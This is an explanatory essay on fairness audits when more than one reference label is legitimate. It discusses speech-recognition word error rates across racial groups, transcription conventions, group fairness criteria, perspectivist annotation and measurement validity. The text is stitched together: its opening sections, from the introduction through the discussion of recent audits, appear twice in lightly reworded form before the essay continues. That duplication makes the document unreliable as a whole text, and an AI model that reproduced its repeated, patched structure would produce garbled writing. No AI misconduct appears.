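# Fairness evaluation when more than one reference label is legitimate

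## Reference labels and how a fairness audit uses them

A fairness audit of a machine-learning system tests whether the system makes more errors for one group of people than for another. To count errors, the auditor needs a reference label for every input, which is the answer treated as correct. Many papers call this ground truth. For speech recognition, the reference label is a transcript of the recording; for a medical classifier, it may be a doctor's diagnosis. Sometimes only one answer makes sense, but professions and communities often work by different rules, which can give different answers for the same input. The gap in errors that an audit reports between groups can then depend on whose rules supplied the labels.

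Speech transcription provides the simplest example. Suppose a lawyer asks a witness, "Can-- Can-- Can you clarify what you meant in your last response?" The example comes from Depositions by Filevine's *Clean Verbatim*, one firm's rules for transcribing its depositions (sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial). A transcriber following those rules drops the two abandoned attempts and types "Can you clarify what you meant in your last response?" A transcriber on a "full verbatim" job for GoTranscript, a commercial service, would keep them, because that company's guidelines include repetitions and stutters. Those guidelines are reproduced in a comparison of style guides by birdlab (2020), a university lab. The two transcripts have ten and twelve words, and both are correct.

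### Conventions

A convention is a set of rules for producing labels, such as a transcription style guide or a definition of hate speech. Three transcription conventions matter most here. For *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026) asked trained transcribers to transcribe the same recordings under all three. The table applies the paper's definitions to an invented sentence from an eyewitness.

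| Convention | What the transcriber does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Keeps everything, including fillers, repetitions and false starts | It was, um, sort of dark when he was go- going home. |
| Non-verbatim | Removes disfluencies and tidies the grammar to give the intended meaning | It was dark when he was going home. |
| Legal | Keeps hedges and wording that could matter as evidence, but may smooth over surface slips | It was, um, sort of dark when he was going home. |

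The choice matters for a phrase like "sort of". GoTranscript lists it as filler, alongside "um", but a lawyer cross-examining the eyewitness would want to keep it.

"Legal" is the least precise of these names. In *Grau v. Procter & Gamble Co* (1963), a United States court read the federal statute on court reporters as requiring a verbatim record of "all" proceedings, and held that the reporter has no authority to edit. The transcript in that case included the laughter. A Navy manual's section on *Slips of the Tongue, False Starts* also requires court-martial reporters to write all of them down. By contrast, Parrot's *Clean Verbatim*, another set of deposition rules, uses full verbatim for the witness and clean verbatim for the attorneys and everyone else in the same document. The legal convention of Choi and colleagues is therefore one of several legal styles, and a courtroom reporter who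 used it might be breaking the rules.

Reference transcripts are also produced in different ways. Some projects have people transcribe from scratch. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) audited four commercial recognisers using a corpus that was transcribed differently. A tool built on Microsoft's speech recogniser drafted the transcripts, and trained linguists then checked them by hand. This saves a lot of labour, but it may carry some of the recogniser's tendencies into the reference, since a checker can easily overlook an "um" that the draft left out.

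In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) give five transcripts of one sentence from a speaker with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, and call all five valid. The fullest includes every fragment and repetition, and the shortest is "He wanted to, they were having a ball." Whether a given transcription convention is valid needs to be tested separately. Style guides are not much help with this because, as birdlab notes, they tend to present their rules as self-evident.

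Institutions still have decent reasons to insist on one set of rules. The Judicial Conference's *Transcript Format*, which governs page layout in the US federal courts, doesn't allow anyone to authorise an exception, partly because transcripts are sold by the page and a page has to be the same unit everywhere. Similarly, using a single reference in a benchmark makes two systems' scores comparable. An audit or benchmark's enforced reference is the convention it uses to score every output.

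### Scoring one sentence

Speech audits mostly measure error with the word error rate, or WER:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions in the shortest series of word edits that turns the reference into the system's output. N is the number of words in the reference.

Take the cleaned version of the lawyer's question as the reference, without capitals or punctuation, and suppose a system makes a few mistakes:

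- Reference: can you clarify what you meant in your last response
- Output: can you clarify that what you mint in last response

The system inserted "that", substituted "mint" for "meant" and deleted "your". That makes three errors over ten reference words, a WER of 0.30, or 30%. A perfect output scores 0. The rate can go above 1 because a system can insert any number of words.

WER gives every word the same weight. Mei and colleagues point out that for the phrase "the metrics", the outputs "metrics" and "the mets" both score 0.5, although only "metrics" keeps the meaning. The reference's two roles in the formula matter more for fairness. It determines which words count as errors, and its length is the denominator.

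### An audit, step by step

Much of the later work is modeled on *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). Its procedure is still current, although the systems it tested are long out of date.

An auditor begins by sampling inputs from each group. Koenecke and colleagues drew on two collections of recorded interviews, one with Black speakers in three places in the eastern United States and one with white speakers in California. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched them across the two groups by length and by the speaker's age and gender, so that an effect of age, for example, would not be attributed to race. The matching left 2,141 snippets per group, a total of 19.8 hours of audio from 73 Black and 42 white speakers.

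Next the auditor obtains reference transcripts. Human experts had already transcribed both collections, but in separate projects, so Koenecke and colleagues standardised the transcripts. They changed "aks" to "ask", because no recogniser spells the word the way some speakers of African American English pronounce it. They replaced "gonna" with "going to" and "cuz" with "cause" in both the human and machine transcripts, and removed expletives and fillers such as "um" and "uh" from both. They removed fillers because recognisers handle them differently from one another, as human transcribers might too. They also deleted the markers for unintelligible speech, which occurred in 16% of the Black speakers' snippets and 11% of the white speakers', and reported nearly identical results when they excluded those snippets altogether.

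The resulting convention is a hybrid. It drops fillers, as a non-verbatim transcript does, but the methods section lists no rule for deleting repeated words or false starts. According to Mei and colleagues, OpenAI took the steps in the text-cleaning software it released with Whisper, its widely used speech recogniser, from this earlier academic work, so one research team's decision about one dataset became a default for other people's evaluations.

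The auditor then runs the systems (here, commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft) and computes each group's error against the references. Averaged over the five services, the WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's service did best, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's worst, at 0.45 and 0.23. To compute a group's error rate, an auditor can either average the scores of separate recordings or pool all the group's words as if they were one long recording. When Mei and colleagues tried both on their own data, averaging by recording gave rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher, but the difference between their groups stayed about the same.

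The last step is to report the group gap, the difference between the groups' error rates. Koenecke and colleagues found a gap of 0.16, or 16 percentage points. Averages understate how unequal the experience was. A transcript with a WER above 0.5 is close to useless, and 23% of the Black speakers' snippets were above that level, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' snippets.

The references alone probably don't explain all of that gap. Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", for which the reference text was identical for a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. Error rates for the Black speakers were still about twice as high on most services (0.13 against 0.07 on Microsoft's). A transcription convention can do little to create a difference when both speakers have the same reference, and the researchers concluded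 that the systems had been trained on too little Black speech. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate race from region, because the two groups came from opposite sides of the country.

### More recent audits

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), which studies how shrinking speech models affects fairness, still measures fairness by WER per group. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) find that studies use inconsistent methods to conclude that performance is unequal, and show on one benchmark how poor practice can lead to wrong conclusions.

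In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine publicly downloadable models on Fair-Speech, a Meta collection in which speakers in the United States read the same prompted sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. On Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model on this collection, the WER was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. On Whisper-large-v3 it was 10.2% and 9.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. People reading a set sentence aloud produce few false starts, so transcripts made under different conventions should differ less than they would for an interview, and I would be surprised if the choice of convention explained much of the gap here.

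## Reference labels and how a fairness audit uses them

A fairness audit tests whether a machine-learning system makes more errors for one group of people than for another. To count errors, the auditor needs a reference label for every input, which is the answer treated as correct. Many papers call this ground truth. For speech recognition, the label is a transcript of the recording; for a medical classifier, it may be a doctor's diagnosis. Sometimes only one answer makes sense, but professions and communities often follow different rules, which can give different answers for the same input. The size of the error gap that an audit reports between groups can then depend on whose rules the auditor used.

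Speech transcription is the simplest example. Suppose a lawyer questioning a witness says, "Can-- Can-- Can you clarify what you meant in your last response?" The sentence comes from *Clean Verbatim*, the rules for transcribers at the firm Depositions by Filevine, which handles depositions (sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial). A transcriber who follows those rules drops the two abandoned attempts and types "Can you clarify what you meant in your last response?" A transcriber on a "full verbatim" job for GoTranscript, a commercial service, would keep them, because its guidelines include repetitions and stutters among the things to transcribe (reproduced in a university lab's comparison of style guides; birdlab, 2020). The first transcript has ten words and the second has twelve, but neither transcriber has made a mistake.

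### Conventions

A convention is a set of rules for producing labels, such as a transcription style guide or a definition of hate speech. Three transcription conventions matter most here. In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026) had trained transcribers write out the same recordings under all three. The table applies the paper's definitions to an invented sentence from an eyewitness.

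| Convention | What the transcriber does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Keeps everything, including fillers, repetitions and false starts | It was, um, sort of dark when he was go- going home. |
| Non-verbatim | Removes disfluencies and tidies the grammar to give the intended meaning | It was dark when he was going home. |
| Legal | Keeps hedges and wording that could matter as evidence, but may smooth over surface slips | It was, um, sort of dark when he was going home. |

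Whether a reference transcript keeps filler words can affect its meaning. GoTranscript lists "sort of" as filler, alongside "um", but a lawyer cross-examining an eyewitness would want "sort of" kept in.

"Legal" is the loosest of these names because it covers several transcription styles. In *Grau v. Procter & Gamble Co* (1963), a United States court read the federal statute on court reporters as requiring a verbatim record of "all" proceedings, and concluded that a reporter has no authority to edit. The transcript in that case included the laughter. A Navy manual's section on *Slips of the Tongue, False Starts* likewise tells court-martial reporters to write all of them down. Parrot's *Clean Verbatim*, another set of deposition rules, uses full verbatim for the witness and clean verbatim for the attorneys and everyone else in the same document. The legal convention of Choi and colleagues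 is therefore only one of several, and a courtroom reporter who used it might be breaking the rules.

Reference transcripts are also made in different ways. Some projects have people transcribe from scratch. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) audited four commercial recognisers on a corpus that was transcribed in two steps. A tool built on Microsoft's speech recogniser produced a draft, and trained linguists then checked it by hand. This saves a lot of labour, but it may also carry some of the recogniser's tendencies into the reference, since a checker can easily overlook an "um" that the draft left out.

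In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) transcribe one sentence from a speaker with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, in five ways and call all five valid. The fullest version includes every fragment and repetition, while the shortest is "He wanted to, they were having a ball." Deciding whether a given transcription convention is valid requires separate tests. Style guides are not much help because, as birdlab notes, they tend to present their rules as truths that need no defence.

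Institutions have decent reasons to insist on one set of rules. The Judicial Conference's *Transcript Format*, which governs transcripts in the US federal courts, forbids anyone to authorise exceptions to its format, partly because transcripts are priced per page and the format of a page has to be the same everywhere. Using a single reference in a benchmark similarly makes two systems' scores comparable. An audit or benchmark's enforced reference is the convention it uses to score every output.

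### Scoring one sentence

Speech audits mostly measure error with the word error rate, or WER:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the shortest series of edits that turns the reference into the system's output. N is the number of words in the reference.

Take the cleaned version of the lawyer's question as the reference, without capitals or punctuation, and suppose a system makes a few mistakes:

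- Reference: can you clarify what you meant in your last response
- Output: can you clarify that what you mint in last response

The system inserted "that", substituted "mint" for "meant" and deleted "your". These three errors over ten reference words give a WER of 0.30, or 30%. A perfect output scores 0. The rate can go above 1 because a system can insert any number of words.

WER gives every word the same weight. Mei and colleagues point out that for the phrase "the metrics", the outputs "metrics" and "the mets" both score 0.5, although only "metrics" keeps the meaning. It matters more for fairness that the reference determines which words count as errors and also sets the denominator, which is the number of words in the reference.

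### An audit, step by step

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the model for much of the later work. Its procedure is still current, although the systems tested are long out of date.

An auditor first samples inputs from each group. Koenecke and colleagues used two collections of recorded interviews, one with Black speakers in three places in the eastern United States and one with white speakers in California. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched them across groups by length and by the speaker's age and gender, so that an effect of age, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of race. This left 2,141 snippets per group, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers, with 19.8 hours of audio in total.

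Next the auditor obtains references. Human experts had already transcribed both collections, but as two separate projects, so Koenecke and colleagues cleaned the transcripts to make them consistent. They changed "aks" to "ask", because no recogniser spells the word the way some speakers of African American English pronounce it. In both the human and machine transcripts, they replaced "gonna" with "going to" and "cuz" with "cause", and removed expletives and fillers such as "um" and "uh". They explained that recognisers handle such words differently from one another and that human transcribers might too. They also deleted the markers for unintelligible speech, which occurred in 16% of snippets in the Black speakers' collection and 11% in the white speakers', and got nearly identical results when they excluded those snippets altogether.

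The result is a distinct, hybrid convention. It drops fillers, as a non-verbatim transcript does, but the methods section lists no rule for deleting repeated words or false starts. According to Mei and colleagues, the steps in the text-cleaning software behind Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, come from this earlier academic work, so a decision that one research team made for one dataset became a default for other people's evaluations.

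Once the references are ready, the auditor runs the systems (here, commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft) and computes the error for each group. The average WER over the five services was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's service did best, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's did worst, at 0.45 and 0.23. An auditor can average the error rates of separate recordings or pool all of a group's words and compute a single rate. When Mei and colleagues tried both on their own data, averaging by recording gave rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher, but the difference between their groups stayed about the same.

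The last step is to report the group gap, the difference between the groups' error rates. Koenecke and colleagues found a gap of 0.16. These averages hide a more lopsided split among the worst transcripts. WER was above 0.5, the level at which the researchers suggest treating a transcript as unusable, for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers' snippets.

The references alone probably did not produce all of that gap. Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", for which the reference text was identical for a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. Error rates for the Black speakers were still about twice as high on most services (0.13 against 0.07 on Microsoft's). A transcription convention has little room to create a difference when both speakers have the same reference text. Koenecke and colleagues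 thought the systems had probably been trained on too little Black speech. They acknowledge that the design does not separate race from region, because the two groups came from opposite sides of the country.

### More recent audits

Researchers still measure fairness by WER per group, as *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) does in studying how shrinking speech models affects fairness. But in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) find that studies use inconsistent methods to conclude that performance is unequal, and they use one benchmark to show how poor practice can lead to wrong conclusions.

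In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine publicly downloadable models on Fair-Speech, a collection from Meta in which speakers in the United States read the same prompted sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine models. On Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model on this collection, the WER was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. On Whisper-large-v3, it was 10.2% and 9.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. People produce fewer fillers and false starts when reading a set sentence aloud than in an interview, so the choice of convention probably explains little of the gap here.

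The same audit shows that which system has the larger gap can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Wav2Vec2-large, the oldest design of the nine, had error rates of 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers. The difference is about 15 points, compared with 6 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, but the ratio is only 1.6 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for Qwen. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the absolute rates and a relative measure, which seems right, since a system can look fair when its error rates are similarly high for every group.

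### Three criteria of group fairness

Outside speech recognition, many audited systems give a yes-or-no output, and auditors have formal fairness criteria for such systems. In these criteria, Ŷ is the system's output, Y is the reference label, and G is the group, which is either a or b.

Equal opportunity requires that, among cases whose reference label is positive, the system gives a positive output equally often in both groups:

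$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b, Y=1)$$

Equalized odds is stricter. It requires the same equality among cases whose reference label is negative as well, so that false alarms are equally common too:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1$$

Demographic parity compares only how often each group gets a positive output:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

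*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) shows the difference with a fictional insurer's fraud detector, applied to 42 claims from men and 21 from women. Among claims whose reference label is "fraudulent", the detector flags 7 of 14 from men (50%) and 2 of 7 from women (29%), so equal opportunity fails. Among legitimate claims, it wrongly flags 6 of 28 from men (21%) and 6 of 14 from women (43%), which also breaches equalized odds. Demographic parity depends only on the share of all claims flagged, which is 13 of 42 for men (31%) and 8 of 21 for women (38%).

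An auditor can calculate those last two percentages without knowing which claims were really fraudulent. If the insurer adopted another definition of fraud and relabelled every claim, the percentages would stay the same, but the rates behind equal opportunity and equalized odds could all change, because both criteria take Y as given. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) therefore lists the existence of a ground truth among the things to establish before choosing a criterion.

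Demographic parity is not much of an escape from the problem. A detector that flagged claims at random, at the same rate for men and women, would satisfy it. It also has no obvious counterpart in transcription, where there is no "positive" transcript to hand out equally. As Choi and colleagues observe, speech audits have to replace these probabilities with an average loss for each group. If h(x) is the system's output for a recording x, and r(x) is the reference, the group gap is

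$$\mathbb{E}[\text{WER}(h(x), r(x)) \mid G=a] - \mathbb{E}[\text{WER}(h(x), r(x)) \mid G=b]$$

Both terms depend on the reference, just as equalized odds depends on Y. An audit that enforces one convention assigns each recording a single reference r(x) and computes everything else from it. But the lawyer's stammered question had two correct transcripts, and the eyewitness's sentence had three. The gap could change if the audit used another, equally defensible reference.

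## When two different labels for the same input are both legitimate

Two transcripts of the same recording may differ because someone made a mistake, because two people applied the same rules differently, or because they followed different rules. In a spreadsheet, all three cases appear as two cells that don't match. An auditor has to tell them apart, because the two transcripts are equally defensible as references only when they follow different rules.

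### Sorting the differences

A label is a mistake if no defensible rule would produce it. In one murder case, a suspect talked about showing a man a ticket, but the transcript read "shot a man to kill", which is wrong under any style guide, verbatim or clean. The simplest way to test a single doubtful label is to play the recording to the annotator again and see whether they withdraw it.

An auditor with thousands of labels needs a statistical method. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe one they used with paid online workers, who marked how two medical terms in a sentence were related (for example, whether a drug treats or causes a disease). They measured how far each worker's answers were from everyone else's on the same sentences, and how often the worker agreed with any other individual. They treat a worker as low quality if the worker regularly disagrees with the crowd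 and has no like-minded colleague. Before computing these measures, they set aside the least clear sentences so that workers aren't penalized for being given them. They report that the measures are more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. The method has a flaw for fairness work, because a careful annotator who is the only member of their community in the pool could produce exactly the same pattern as a careless one.

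Annotators can also disagree while following the same convention. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences describes how, when antibiotics ran short in the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. One reader could infer the relation "antibiotics treat typhus", since the shortage would otherwise not matter. A more literal reader finds no relation between the two terms. Both had the same instructions and neither was careless. Giving the item to more people under those instructions tests whether it is ambiguous. An ambiguous item keeps splitting people between two or more answers, whereas a slip should stay isolated. In these experiments, the share of workers choosing each answer settled at about 15 workers per sentence. Many datasets don't allow the test because, by Aroyo and Welty's account, more than 90% of the examples are often seen by only one annotator.

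A difference between conventions is more predictable. Anyone who knows the rules for a clean transcript can produce most of it from the verbatim one without hearing the recording. An auditor can therefore write the supposed rule as a small program and count how many of the differences it explains. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) did this with four human and two machine transcripts of ten hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. The programs looked for dropped fillers and repetitions, for contracted forms such as "gonna", and for 17 points of grammar on which the dialect differs from standard American English. Fillers, restarts and repetitions explained the largest share of the differences, followed by grammar. Contractions explained very little.

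The same data show why such a comparison needs a baseline. Heuser and colleagues ordered two of the human transcripts from the same company, Rev, under the same style guide, but added a tag to the second order meant to attract transcribers who knew the dialect. When one transcript was scored against the other as if it were a system's output, the word error rate was roughly 10%, the lowest for any pair of human transcripts. The highest was about 20%. So before attributing a 20% difference to two conventions, an auditor would do well to order two transcripts under one of them and measure how much they differ.

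*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a less demanding method, in which annotators record the rule behind each label as they assign it. Annotation projects rarely keep this information. With it, an auditor could see whether two annotators read the same rule differently or relied on rules from different guides. A label is worth rechecking if the annotator can cite no rule for it.

### Eight transcripts of a restaurant conversation

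Telling legitimate differences from errors can still be very hard. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment in which eight trained people transcribed the same recording. They describe the results as "different legitimate interpretive stances" rather than errors, but the details of the experiment don't support that reading very well.

Eight transcribers each transcribed a phone recording, just over four minutes long, of five adults talking over a meal in a busy restaurant in the north-east of England. The transcribers were experienced professionals working on the pilot for a large collection of spoken British English. Their transcripts ran from 656 to 883 words. The researchers aligned the transcripts and found 170 turns (stretches of talk by one speaker). All eight transcribers had written only five turns identically, the longest of which was "yeah it is". For 78 turns, no two transcripts matched.

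All eight transcribers had the same written conventions, so differences between conventions cannot explain the result, except where the shared rules left a choice open. Some of the variation looks like mishearing. Five people wrote "ostensibly", two wrote "extensively", and one wrote "ostensively". Transcribers also disagreed about who was speaking, and when two of them assign the same line to different speakers, at least one must be wrong.

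Other cases are harder to classify. Four of the eight transcribers wrote "don't get too excited" where the other four wrote nothing. Those four may have missed a quiet remark, or heard it but been unable to make it out. Only one transcriber recorded "it's hard to find exactly what this stuff is". Either seven professionals missed it or one imagined it, and we can't determine which by majority vote. Where one transcript has "that's what I said", others have "that's what I was thinking", although the two phrases hardly sound alike. Transcripts of the same turn also differ between "gonna" and "going to", which could be a lapse from the house rules or an honest difference in hearing. The researchers did not try to measure accuracy because nobody had a correct transcript to compare with.

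Speech recorded in a noisy restaurant is hard to transcribe, and clearer audio would leave fewer ambiguities. Choi and colleagues limit their claim to disagreements that arise from different transcription policies, but the eight transcribers shared a policy, so the experiment is better evidence of how much people vary under a single policy. Stronger evidence for their view comes from transcripts that people deliberately made under different policies.

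### The legitimate reference set

Choi and colleagues give a formal definition of the idea that one input can have several correct labels. Let x be an input, such as a recording, and p a convention. The reference r⁽ᵖ⁾(x) is the label that a trained annotator following p would give to x. If P is the set of legitimate conventions, then the legitimate reference set for x is

$$R(x;P) = \{\, r^{(p)}(x) \mid p \in P \,\}$$

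For the eyewitness's hesitant sentence about the dark, P contains the verbatim, non-verbatim and legal conventions, and R contains three different transcripts. If the witness had said "He left at nine" without hesitating, all three conventions would produce the same transcript, and R would have one member. Whether an auditor has a real choice of transcript can therefore depend on how the speaker talks, even when the conventions are the same.

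The notation simplifies by treating r⁽ᵖ⁾(x) as one fixed text, although the restaurant recording had eight texts under a single convention. This probably does little harm when the recording is clear. If it is noisy, an auditor could replace each fixed text with the range of texts that trained people produce under that convention.

The evaluation then depends on which conventions belong in P. Choi and colleagues set three conditions, the most demanding of which is institutional recognition: a professional guideline, annotation manual or domain standard must specify the convention. Their examples include CHAT, a transcription format for clinical and child language, and the standards of the National Court Reporters Association in the United States.

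This condition excludes newly invented rules but, read strictly, it also excludes unwritten conventions, such as a community's settled way of writing its own speech when no manual records it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the conventions with institutional standing often come from researchers who study a community and not from its members, and they would like P to grow to include conventions made by or with the people whose speech is under evaluation.

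Even established professionals can lack a common standard. *Written evidence (POL0002)*, Harrington's submission to the UK Parliament, reports that experts who transcribe forensic recordings use highly specialised skills and generally manage their procedures carefully, including by taking steps to limit cognitive bias. But no regulation covers them, so their practice would not count as recognised if recognition required a regulator's approval.

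Conversely, a convention can have institutional backing and still be prejudiced, because the institutions may share the prejudice. Rev's style guide instructed transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". Heuser and colleagues observe that this instruction is ambiguous for a dialect whose grammar many schools teach as wrong. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly. A transcriber who applies standard grammar may type "she is working", which describes what she is doing now. The rule has the company's authority and is sensibly meant to make transcripts readable, but the transcript has changed what the speaker said.

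A convention must also have a coherent purpose that justifies its choices. Keeping hesitations helps a clinician assess speech, and removing them helps a general reader. Deleting every third word fails this requirement because it serves no purpose. The requirement is easy to meet, since people rarely maintain a useless convention. The purpose also doesn't have to fit the setting. Choi and colleagues apply a legal convention to clinical interviews because, they argue, rules for preserving hedges may be just as informative there. By the same reasoning, a guide written to make podcasts readable could supply the references for a medical audit.

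The remaining condition is that nobody built the convention after the fact to raise or lower a particular system's score. An auditor can largely meet it by publishing the conventions before running any system. But a convention can favour a system unintentionally. In the study by Choi and colleagues, Rev's transcribers produced all the references under guidelines from Rev AI, the company's speech recognition arm, and five of the seven system configurations tested were Rev AI's own. Heuser and colleagues had already found that Rev's human and machine transcripts were the most alike of those they compared. They attributed this to the shared style guide and to training data from the same pool of transcribers. References like these satisfy the condition, since nobody designed them to match a system's errors, but they may still give Rev AI's systems an advantage.

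### Choosing between two style guides

Often, more than one convention will meet the three conditions. Suppose an auditor is testing a recogniser that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients, and can choose between a verbatim style guide and a clean one, both of which meet the conditions. What the auditor should do next depends on who, if anyone, has the authority to set the correct label, and that is disputed.

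Perspectivists want to keep differing labels instead of merging them into one. Aroyo and Welty made an early case for this with a list of seven "myths" about annotation, among them that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is a sign of poor work. In one of their example sentences, patients with severe kidney failure who received a certain drug show signs of a disease. Some annotators labelled the disease a side effect of the drug, and others labelled the drug the cause of the disease. The official definitions separate the two relations, but most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty would record how many people chose each label and use the whole distribution.

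*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to the scoring of systems. It argues that annotators disagree even about questions with a single answer, and that the sources of disagreement include the data and the context as well as the annotator. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a medical example in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. Each radiologist disagreed with the majority diagnosis on at least 11% of the images.

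Cabitza and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers gather many judgements but may still combine them into a single label, while in the strong form they keep all the labels through training and evaluation. An auditor who took the weak view would consult both style guides and could then settle on one transcript. An auditor who took the strong view would commission transcripts under both guides and score the recogniser against each.

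Aroyo and Welty would probably distrust the guides themselves. In their experience, making guidelines more precise removes disagreement without improving quality, because annotators have to make choices they don't believe in. Their example is a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". One project's guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as static, and so to label Lewinsky as located in the capital, although on an obvious reading she had left it.

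Perspectivism has drawbacks. Cabitza and colleagues list the expense of hiring several annotators, the poor fit with standard methods, and the difficulty of validating a model without a unique correct answer. They also call separating subjectivity from error an open problem, and the restaurant transcripts present that same problem. Keeping every label means keeping careless labels and those from annotators with racist beliefs. Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" is hard to reconcile with their own practice of marking some workers as low quality.

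Researchers still actively argue for perspectivism. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concludes that people manufacture ground truth through a series of choices, many of them invisible. It objects to statistical methods that treat annotators as noisy sensors and minority views as measurement errors. However, when selecting papers for the review, two of three reviewers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining disputes until they reached consensus. This kind of decision requires a single label, because a paper is either in the review or out of it.

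Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe two ways of labelling data and consider neither superior. Descriptive labelling records what annotators believe, as a survey does. Prescriptive labelling has them apply one standard, set out in written guidelines, whatever they personally think. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, and a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two, and whose labels neither capture opinion properly nor follow one rule consistently.

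In a small experiment to show the contrast, 60 annotators in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement between annotators and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect).

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
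| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions. An organisation that has written a one-sentence definition may believe it has a convention when its annotators are mostly using their own judgement. Auditors can check for this by having inputs labelled again under detailed guidelines. If most of the disagreement disappears, it came more from missing rules than from careless work.

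High agreement shows that people followed the guidelines, but they could follow bad guidelines just as faithfully, so Aroyo and Welty's objection applies here. Röttger and colleagues reply that written guidelines at least make the chosen standard visible, so outsiders can challenge it. They concede that choosing one standard risks disregarding minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

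On this view, the auditor of the medical recogniser should first find out what the labels are for. If the hospital has a transcription policy and wants to know how well the system follows it, the auditor should use the matching style guide, train the transcribers in it and publish it with the results. If the aim is to learn how patients and doctors would each write down the same speech, imposing either guide would defeat the purpose. The auditor should not hand out both guides and let each transcriber pick.

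Both camps are concerned with whose judgement the label records. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) ask instead whether the label measures the intended concept. They borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, the thing one wants to know about, and its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into data. Even measuring height involves such choices. Shoes don't normally count towards a person's height, but they may matter to someone designing a workspace. For a wheelchair user, sitting height may be the relevant measure, because a kitchen designed around standing height could put the worktop out of reach.

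Their medical example, which has higher stakes, concerns some US health programmes that offer extra care to the patients with the greatest needs. Models select those patients by predicting the cost of their care, but patients with poor access to care cost less than others who are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Perspectivist methods would not have exposed this fault, because annotators could all agree on what a patient's care had cost even though that label is a poor measure of need.

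Jacobs and Wallach therefore test a measure for reliability (whether it gives similar results when repeated) and for validity. Validity includes whether the measure captures all of the relevant concept and how its use affects people. Researchers now apply the framework well beyond fairness audits. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), for instance, uses it to examine language models that grade other systems' output. Some concepts remain contested, with several defensible meanings. Jacobs and Wallach require whoever measures such a concept to state which meaning the measure represents, but they don't require everyone to agree on that meaning first.

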